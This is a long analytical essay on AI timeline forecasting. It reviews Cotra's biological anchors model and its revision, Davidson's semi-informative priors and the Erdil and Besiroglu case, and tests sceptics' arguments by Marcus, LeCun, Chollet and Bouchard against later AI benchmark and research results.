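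Ryan Calo gave grounds for his estimate that human-level AI is far off, but little evidence. The estimate comes from a 2018 debate about Sophia, a robot to which Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship, and is reprinted in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2018). Calo thought that arguing about robot rights distracted people from the harm that machines already do. He wrote that there was no hurry, because AI was between a century and infinity away from approximating all aspects of human cognition. In a note, he cited an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that general AI is far off, and added that people contest this only "in the same way climate change is contested". The only testimony in the note was a remark by an unnamed Australian expert that robots were about as smart as insects.

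Calo described a consensus that the field was far from general AI, not that it was a century away. Estimating a date from present ability also requires a rate of progress, and he gave none. Researchers did not agree on a century either. In a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 352 AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others in the same survey, who were asked about automating all occupations, gave 121 years. Climate scientists, by contrast, can support their consensus with physical models that other people can test.

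Replying to Calo in Cato Unbound, the economist David Friedman agreed that human-level AI was unlikely in the next decade or two, but called Calo's confidence "wholly unjustified". He thought a computer as powerful as a human brain should be achievable within a few decades if hardware kept improving at its current rate. But he said nobody knew whether or when anyone could write the program to run on it, so it could come next week, next century or never.

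Friedman gave two examples of forecasts that proved wrong. Before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best Go players, most experts thought that a program that could do so was at least five to ten years away. In the 1960s, nearly every significant figure expected population growth to bring disaster soon, and Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famines in the 1970s, but extreme poverty and hunger declined instead. Friedman concluded that a confident prediction a century ahead is worth almost nothing unless it concerns something like the orbits of asteroids. If he is right, nobody can be confident that human-level AI will arrive this century either.

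### Biological anchors

Friedman's split between hardware and programs resembles the most influential model of AI timelines, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train "transformative" AI, and when someone could afford it. She pictured this AI as a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research.

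Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra estimated the number using comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

The most plausible anchor is the human brain. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the calculation. Matching the brain would take a network of about 10¹⁵ weights, compared with 10¹¹ in GPT-3. Cotra extrapolated from past systems to estimate that training such a network would take H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the "horizon", the number of seconds before the system gets feedback on how well it has done. The horizon is one second for playing a slot machine but might be ten years for starting a company. If H is a day,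 training takes nearly 10³⁵ FLOP.

One of the stranger anchors was the total computation done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. Cotra spread 90% of the weight across the anchors and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

The date then depends on how fast "effective compute" grows. This is the computing power available for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If training needs N FLOP, the largest training run today uses N₀, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then the wait in years is

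log(N/N₀) / log(g).

Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, getting from 10²³ to 10³⁵ takes about 22 years. The full model, which averages over the anchors and lets growth slow, gave a median of about 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* includes the results of Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions.

| Version | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
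|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |

The 2020 report's best guess was about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Anyone who relied on its model at the time would have said that transformative AI was probably decades away, but would also have given it nearly a one-in-five chance of arriving within 16 years. Few people who say "decades away" have a chance that high in mind.

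### Cotra's revision and the post-mortem

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, for reasons listed in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Most importantly, she had come to think that an AI system able to do most of the work of AI research would be transformative, because it could speed up the development of everything else. This lower bar changed what she was forecasting more than how fast she expected AI to progress. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Finally, deep learning had not "hit a wall" in those two years, which made her modestly more confident in it.

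Cotra suspected that she was changing her mind too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. She also acknowledged social pressure in the other direction. Most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. These pressures make her revision weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

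In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses Crox's figures to explain what went wrong.

Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computing would fall, but she badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Together with a few smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In the simple formula, that cuts the time to reach 10³⁵ FLOP from 22 years to 12. Crox put the new figures into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030.

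The estimate for algorithms came mainly from one study. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, since researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad ability. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without her adjustment, the estimate would have been far too low. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input and spent less time on it than on any other.

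The data refute Cotra's growth rate, but they don't confirm the date of 2030, because transformative AI has not yet arrived. A model's faulty input is also easier to find once the answer seems wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s, but that the influential models lack independent validation. These models are therefore weak support for a confident forecast of any date.

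In the post-mortem, Alexander also explains why the model put less than 10% probability on arrival as early as today's median forecast. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had called the model overconfident because it treated core inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single fixed numbers. Cotra was unsure of that rate, but the final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty. If she had entered a range of rates, the model would have given more probability to both early and late dates.

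Yudkowsky had criticised the model for a different reason. He expected a new approach to AI to make calculations about existing methods irrelevant, and Alexander judged that none had appeared by early 2026. But Yudkowsky had also pointed out that if deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would spend the decades until then looking for something better and might well find it. Even a forecaster who is sure that deep learning will fail has to allow for that possibility.

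### Getting a late date out of the model

Someone who thinks human-level AI is far off could accept Cotra's method and change the inputs, but raising the amount of computation needed doesn't delay the forecast much. At 10.7-fold annual growth, each extra factor of ten adds about one year, so a forecaster who thinks Cotra's requirement is a million times too low would add about six years.

Slower growth is a stronger argument for a distant date. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending every year for decades, and at some point chips and electricity will run short. If effective compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, each factor of ten would take nearly six years, and closing a thousandfold gap would take 17. This is a reasonable case for a distant median. But a forecaster could be nearly certain of a distant date only if they were nearly certain both that a large gap remains and that growth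 will slow before the gap closes.

The remaining option is to doubt deep learning itself. Cotra assumed an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would work if scaled up with a large but not astronomical amount of computing power. Lowering only this number to 5% would cut the chance by 2036 from 18% to roughly 1%. The model would then give a confidently distant date, but only because the forecaster had assumed that deep learning is almost certainly not enough, which would need support from outside the model.

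### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's earlier model, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, doesn't depend on any view about deep learning. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built human-level AI. Davidson asked what probability this person should have given in 2021 that someone would build a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human.

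The mathematics goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might have produced human-level AI but failed. The most important input is the probability of success that one would have given the first trial. If this was 1 in X, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next m years is, on Davidson's preferred settings,

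m / (X + n + m − 1).

Laplace's own rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so X is 2, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036. Davidson thought 50% was absurd for the first year of AI research. He looked instead at how often ambitious technologies succeed when a serious scientific field is trying to build them, and at how often technology transforms work and society. From these he estimated a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A middle value of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance by 2036.

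Counting calendar years ignores the growth of the field, so Davidson also defined a trial as a given percentage increase in the total research done, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the next 15 years would contain many more trials.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
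| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The percentages are chances of human-level AI by 2036. Davidson averaged over these versions, gave more weight to those that made past failures less surprising, and assigned an initial 10% probability to human-level AI being impossible. The resulting estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 1% to 18% for 2036.

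Of the models here, this one most supports the view that human-level AI is far off, because it gives an 80% chance that human-level AI won't arrive this century. But it also gives an 8% chance that it will arrive by 2036, which is too high to be nearly certain that it won't. Davidson found that decades of failure are only weak evidence for a low probability. To go much below 5%, a forecaster would need to have expected, before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

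Under this formula, a figure of 0.1% by 2032 would be extreme. After 71 years of failure and with six to go, X would have to be about 5,900. That means a forecaster in 1956 would have had to think that AI research needed about 5,900 years to reach even odds of success. Davidson found it hard to justify any first-year chance below 1 in 3,000.

A reader commenting below *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial" and nobody can sensibly assign one a probability. Davidson replies that the trials need not be literal. They are a way to generate a family of probability curves, and his results depend much more on the inputs than on the family. This answers the technical objection, but he acknowledges that the inputs remain highly subjective.

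Another objection is that human-level AI may need several separate breakthroughs. Davidson tried versions of his model in which researchers must reach several goals, sometimes in order. This lowered the probability of human-level AI in the first few decades of research but hardly changed it for 2036, since researchers might already have met some of the goals by 2020.

Davidson leaves open one way to reach a much lower probability. His hypothetical forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Someone who could measure how far these systems are from human level, and how fast they are closing the gap, might have grounds for near-certainty that human-level AI is far off. Since 2021, however, this evidence has come to include systems that finish week-long software tasks and find proofs of famous conjectures. It is hard to see how these results would lower the estimate.

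Taken literally, the critics' claim that no model gives a confidently distant date is wrong. Cotra's conservative version gives 2% by 2036, and Davidson's lowest figure is 1%. But both offered these as the low end of a range, and effective compute has since grown far faster than even Cotra's best guess. Anyone who quotes only the low end needs a reason for rejecting the middle of the range.

### Erdil and Besiroglu

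Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the best-informed recent case for a long wait. Both worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they put human-level AI in 2045 or later. They still expect it to have a large effect, and think the economy will double every year once it arrives.

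They disagree with people who expect human-level AI within a few years mainly over whether AI can speed up its own development through software alone. If AI systems can do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster, progress could keep accelerating without any new chips. Erdil thinks this unlikely. If he is right, the pace depends partly on how fast people can build chip factories, data centres and power plants. He also expects difficulties from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people, such as moving about in a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. He sees no existing trend that, if it continued, would automate everything in two or three years.

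This is a reasoned case, and others can check parts of it. For example, it predicts that AI progress will slow when the supply of chips does. But it doesn't lead to near-certainty. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and remarked that most people would consider this quite aggressive. He noted that the economist William Nordhaus thinks more than a century may remain.

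Erdil's dates have also moved closer. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, his median estimate was that AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs in 40 years, while Cotra said 13 and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, said four. In 2025 Erdil said about 20 years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. The questions differ somewhat, but his median moved from about 2063 to 2040 in three years.

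In the same debate, Erdil put about a 20% chance on AI improving itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Such an AI would be well past human level in cognitive work. So one of the ablest defenders of long timelines now sees a 20% chance of human-level AI within about two years, though he still expects full automation to take longer.

### Slow change is a different claim

Some well-known sceptics mainly dispute how fast AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption takes time. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

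Human-level AI could be invented soon and still transform the economy slowly. This would happen by 2057 if it arrived in 2032 and took 25 years to spread, but also if it arrived in 2052 and took five. An argument for slow adoption therefore doesn't support the later arrival date. A government that cares about the misuse of AI, or about losing control of it, would prepare very differently for the two cases. However, if AI systems can learn some jobs only by doing them, employers who are slow to use AI will also slow its progress towards human level.

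Williams draws the same distinction in his account of responsible scepticism, and counts Narayanan among its defenders. He thinks the best arguments against an imminent, AI-driven transformation show at most that its proponents are wrong about its speed and scale, not about the direction in which AI is heading.

One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. The same reasoning could also apply to human-level AI, which would be extraordinary even if it spread slowly. But anyone who uses this argument still has to say how low the probability is. Davidson tried to estimate it without considering what AI systems can do, and got 8% by 2036.

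## Have the arguments that deep learning is not enough been put to the test?

Under Cotra's model, a forecaster can be confident that human-level AI is far off only if they are already almost certain that deep learning will fall short. That certainty has to rest on an argument about what neural networks cannot do. Sceptics have published several such arguments since 2022, many of which named things that AI systems would fail at. We can now compare those arguments with what the systems went on to do.

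### Marcus and unfamiliar cases

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalise in the wrong way. On his account, a network handles a new input according to how closely it resembles examples from training. It does well on inputs that lie among those examples but poorly on inputs that lie outside them, a situation called distribution shift. Rules written in symbols do not have this limit. For example, anyone who knows that x = y + 2 can find x for every value of y, including values they have never seen.

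Marcus gave examples of errors by deep learning systems in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). A self-driving Tesla did not recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. An image classifier labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. Given a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died.

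Marcus concluded that making networks bigger might already be giving diminishing returns, and that AI would very likely need to combine deep learning with symbolic methods. His most striking evidence was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. The game builds a new dungeon each time it is played, and he suspected that the neural networks lost because they could not rely on memorising the game.

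GPT-4 came out a year later. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, counts three occasions when commentators announced a wall: Marcus's essay, reports in late 2024 that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025. Lovely accepts that each method brings slow gains, then fast ones, then hardly any, but argues that researchers move on to new methods often enough to keep overall progress steady. In late 2024, for instance, gains from bigger models were shrinking at about the time OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a hard problem step by step on a private scratchpad before it answers. Marcus was right that one kind of scaling would bring smaller gains, but progress did not stall.

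Early in 2025, Marcus was more specific in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, listing four abilities that human-level AI needs and language models lacked: applying abstractions to cases unlike those in training, reasoning reliably over abstractions, keeping track of individuals without making things up, and understanding complex sentences. He had listed the same four in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, and he wrote that nobody had found a principled solution to any of them. One of his examples was that OpenAI's o1-mini could not reliably multiply a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one, which a good calculator does without error. He saw "almost zero chance" of human-level AI within two to three years.

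That forecast can be checked in 2028. The four abilities are harder to score because Marcus wants each to be reliable but does not say how many errors that allows, so someone can always cite a single odd mistake as evidence that nothing has changed. He expected a slog in which researchers would solve some of the problems within three years and others later, but he did not say that human-level AI is decades away.

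In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (October 2025), Marcus listed recent setbacks for language models. An Apple study had found that reasoning models still failed under distribution shift, and GPT-5 had been late and underwhelming. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton agreed with Marcus, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was a decade away. Marcus also cited OpenAI's exaggerated claim about mathematics, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly criticized. Only the Apple study bears directly on Marcus's mechanism. Karpathy's decade is too short to support the claim that human-level AI is far off, and the point about mathematics lost its force once AI began proving famous conjectures the following year.

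By November 2026 Marcus's case had become mainly financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. He argued that AI companies use such similar methods that competition leaves them little profit. He still criticized AI systems as unreliable and poor at following instructions. He admitted that he had misjudged the timing, since high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. In December he said in Dubai that human-level AI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

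A fall in share prices could delay human-level AI by slowing the growth of computing power. But it would be weak evidence about what neural networks can learn, because even capable AI would earn its makers little if many rivals sold it cheaply.

### LeCun and multiplying errors

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, doubts language models, not neural networks in general. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In talks from 2023, LeCun argued that a wrong token takes the answer off course for good. If the chance of an error is e at every token, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

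P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000 (about 750 words), P is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. So a model should become less reliable the more it writes, and should almost never complete a long piece of reasoning correctly.

This was a risky prediction, and it failed. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they write more before answering, and agents now complete week-long software tasks that take far more than a thousand tokens. The algebra is correct, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

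The formula treats errors as independent, like separate rolls of a die. Suppose instead that a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 10% of the tokens in its answers to those questions wrong, but makes no errors in its other answers. Its average error rate is still 1%, yet 90% of its answers contain no errors.

The formula also assumes that a model can't recover. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that a model on the wrong track notices and returns with probability c. If pₙ is the chance that it is on track after n steps, then

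pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₙ + c(1 − pₙ),

which settles at c/(c + e). With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the model is on track about 91% of the time, however long it works. Setting c to zero brings back LeCun's formula.

Today's systems do recover from mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and change the code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that solve puzzles by writing and testing small programs. A "refiner" then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. This approach has become so common that ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

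A weaker version of the argument still holds, because some errors go unnoticed and accumulate over a long task. If an agent had a constant chance of a fatal error per hour and completed 40-hour tasks half the time, its chance of completing a t-hour task would be 0.5^(t/40). It would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less, which would be a serious obstacle to having agents work unsupervised. But time horizons have lengthened because newer models make fewer such errors or catch more of them, and LeCun's formula doesn't imply a limit to that improvement.

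LeCun has kept his view. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop instead of which word comes next. World models are also neural networks, so if LeCun is right, the field needs a different kind of deep learning. That is a smaller change than people usually have in mind when they claim that human-level AI is far off.

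### Chollet and learning efficiency

François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, separates skill from intelligence. Developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data, so having many skills is weak evidence of how well a system will handle something new. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. A network trained on most of the internet could have thousands of skills and still not be very intelligent by this measure.

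Unlike most sceptics, Chollet turned his argument into a test, ARC-AGI-1, which he published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on basic notions such as objects and counting, and each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should be little help with new ones. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder rules.

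ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. Players who need fewer actions score higher. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that developers cannot train models on them.

The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

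| Test | Launched | Best AI score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with a company's adapter | March 2026 | 100% |

These scores rose quickly. ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs that must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

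Part of the rise depends on how much a model can retain between moves. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. An adapter preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% when the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and turned on compaction. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reports, that fair comparisons require a standardised setup. That is a reasonable point about comparing models, but a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, so the adapter score is the better guide to what a complete system can do.

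These games test the kind of novelty that Marcus thought had made neural networks fail at NetHack. They also test one of his remedies, the use of symbols. Astra described each game as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening, but a trained network, rather than a programmer, produced these symbols.

A defender of Chollet's argument can still argue that developers prepared their models for the format. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, and developers could train a model on these and similar ones without seeing the hidden games. Smaller models' scores show that success in one format need not carry over to another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Melanie Mitchell makes a related point in Quanta Magazine with the story of a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to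 do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as they can. A set of small games covers few of those skills. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for an "invention gap", which Faisal describes as the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

Chollet's tests made his claims falsifiable, as Popper asked of a theory. Each identified in advance something easy for people and hard for AI, and anyone could see when it stopped being hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about one, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months if we count adapters. If learning efficiency is what separates AI from human level, the gap is closing fast by Chollet's own measurements, at least on tasks of this kind.

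### Six defects of GPT-3

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site where many people expect human-level AI fairly soon, wrote that it was hundreds of years away. The contributor listed six structural defects of GPT-3 and dismissed the idea that clever prompts could fix them. One critic predicted that this passage would age very poorly and suggested revisiting it in 2025.

| Defect of GPT-3 | AI systems in December 2026 |
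|---|---|
| It aims at realistic text, whether or not the text is correct | Partly fixed: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, mainly where a program can check them |
| It can't spend more computation on harder prompts | Fixed: reasoning models work longer on harder problems |
| It has no memory outside its prompt | Partly fixed: agents keep notes and files, but their weights usually stay the same |
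| It can't use outside resources, such as a text file or a calculator | Fixed: agents write files, search the web and run code |
| It can't think unless it is processing a prompt | Partly fixed: one instruction can start hours of work, but something still has to start it |
| It doesn't know that it is a machine learning model | Fixed in practice: models can describe what they are and how they work |

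In four years, three of the six defects have disappeared in practice and the other three have shrunk. The defect the author ranked as most important, indifference to correctness, is still a common complaint.

In replies to critics, the author made riskier claims than in the list. When one critic showed GPT-3 calling a Python program, the author answered that GPT-3 still could not run code, get an error, look it up on Google and adjust the code. The author doubted that a system producing one token at a time could ever work this way. Coding agents now do all of this, and the language models inside them still produce one token at a time.

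The author also called it an ugly hack to have a model summarise its work and pass the summary to itself, and thought such a clumsy method would never lead to human-level AI. Compaction, which works in much the same way, helped triple OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3. The method's elegance was a poor guide to whether it would work, though compaction may still lose information that a better design would keep.

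The post was more cautious about repairs, saying that until someone writes the code, nobody can know how hard one will be or how many years it will take. That is as good a reason to doubt a median forecast hundreds of years away as it is to doubt anyone who promised quick repairs in 2022.

### Six open problems and a chance below 0.1%

The estimate that human-level AI has less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032 comes from Yarrow Bouchard, who made the case in several posts on the EA Forum in late 2025. One of them named six unsolved problems, and Bouchard wrote that language models had made no progress on any of them:

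1. hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into smaller tasks that contain smaller ones still, as making a sandwich includes fetching bread and fetching bread includes walking to the kitchen
2. continual learning
3. learning from video as well as language models learn from text
4. data efficiency, or learning from few examples
5. generalisation to cases that the training data did not cover
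6. reliability

The central example in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard's generous estimate for a professional player is 23 years of practice, which makes people more than 2,500 times faster learners. AlphaStar also stopped learning once its training ended. Some top players suspected that its results levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly found its weaknesses. Bouchard concluded that AlphaStar's skill was fixed, whereas a human player can adapt.

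The argument led to several testable predictions. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, did not expect AI to improve rapidly at agentic tasks, because developers have no collection of examples of these tasks comparable to the text on the internet. Bouchard also suggested tests on which language models would keep scoring near zero, such as making a scientific discovery or playing a video game they had never seen. A later post asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any field, and expressed doubt that they would even with a million times more data and computing power.

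The prediction about video games still held when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, but Astra had proved it wrong by September. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, by July. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Agents later completed week-long software tasks. All three predictions failed within about a year.

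Bouchard's argument about electricity has fared little better. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating the increase developers had already made in reinforcement learning would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Models improved a great deal in the following year without anything like that much electricity, so developers must have had other ways to improve them. The calculation may still be a sound objection to scaling up reinforcement learning.

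AI systems now appear to have made progress on several of the six problems. Week-long software projects require planning at many levels, and new proofs and unfamiliar games require at least some generalisation. Reliability remains a problem, as the gap between 50% and 80% success rates shows. The ARC games are simple and turn-based, so results on them provide little evidence about video.

Suppose, though, that all six problems are still unsolved and that human-level AI needs a solution to each. If each had a 32% chance of a solution by 2032 and the six were independent, the chance of solving all of them would be

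0.32⁶ ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. So a forecaster can reach Bouchard's figure without being very pessimistic about any single problem. But the problems are plainly related. A method that let AI learn from a few examples would also help it to generalise and to keep learning on the job. If one discovery solved all six, the chance would be 32%. The figure of 0.1% therefore depends heavily on treating the problems as separate, and Bouchard gives no evidence that they are.

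Bouchard gives a different reason for the confidence, arguing that accounts of how AI might reach human level within a few years contradict themselves or assume impossible things, and that their defenders have had no good answers. Even if that were true of every published account, AI could reach human level in a way that nobody has described. In a footnote, Bouchard accepts something close to this, writing that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve learning from video. If nobody knows that, nobody can be more than 99.9% sure that it won't happen by 2032. In November 2025 Bouchard nonetheless lowered the estimate further, to well under 0.02% by the end of 2034.

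### Continual learning and data efficiency

Two problems on Bouchard's list remain largely unsolved, and both are better evidence that deep learning is missing something than the failed predictions are.

AI systems now imitate continual learning by keeping records. Frieder's agents learn each ARC-AGI-3 game by trying short series of moves and writing down the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and any reusable scripts. The agents' weights don't change during a game. The system ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the best paper prize in the same contest. Their system records everything the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code.

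These records work for a game that lasts a few hours, but they may not be enough for a job that lasts years. An experienced nurse or electrician knows a great deal that would be hard to write down, and an agent that has to look everything up in its notes may never become as quick or sure. A fair test would be to compare an agent that has spent a year in one job, keeping notes, with a fresh copy given a short handover document. The experienced agent should do the job much better if notes are an adequate substitute for changing the weights, but little better if sceptics are right that the weights must change.

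People often confuse two kinds of data efficiency, learning from scratch with little data and learning a new task with little data after long, general training. AI is still poor at the first. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 another small network, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. The leading models score above 90%, but only after training on vast amounts of text.

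The second kind matters more for most jobs, because employers hire people who already have a general education. Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people needed, which no one would have predicted from AlphaStar's 60,000 years of training. The cost of a model's general education is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because developers pay it once and can then run as many copies of the model as their computers allow.

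Bouchard's stronger point concerns work that leaves few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions, to protect privacy, and business and political negotiations often take place in private. If AI needs thousands of examples of every skill, it should do much worse at such work than at programming. The gap should shrink if broad training lets AI learn a skill from a handful of examples. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, which have plenty of examples and automatic checks, so success there does not refute this argument.

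### The moving meaning of "deep learning"

Marcus has described his target in different ways. He said in a 2022 essay that deep learning was hitting a wall, in 2025 that large language models were not the royal road to AGI, and in 2026 that generative AI was unravelling, for financial reasons. Critics see a retreat, but Marcus says his position has not changed. He told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not get us to AGI. In his own review, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said he would raise the same concerns again.

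The essay partly supports him, since it devotes several paragraphs to the weaknesses of scaling laws and recommends hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols. The systems that succeeded after 2022 were also more than bigger versions of GPT-3. They are trained with reinforcement learning, reason on a scratchpad, run ordinary programs and send their proofs to symbolic checkers. In December 2025, ARC Prize, which began its contest to find out whether AGI needs new ideas, described reasoning systems as a new technology on a par with language models. A sceptic can fairly say that "deep learning is not enough" meant that additions like these were needed.

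Some direct evidence also supports hybrids. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a purely symbolic program that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that won the previous year's contest, the program scored about 32% on the contest's leaderboard, compared with 24% for that network's winning entry. But leading language models now score above 90% on the same test, and when they use symbols, they mostly write the symbols themselves.

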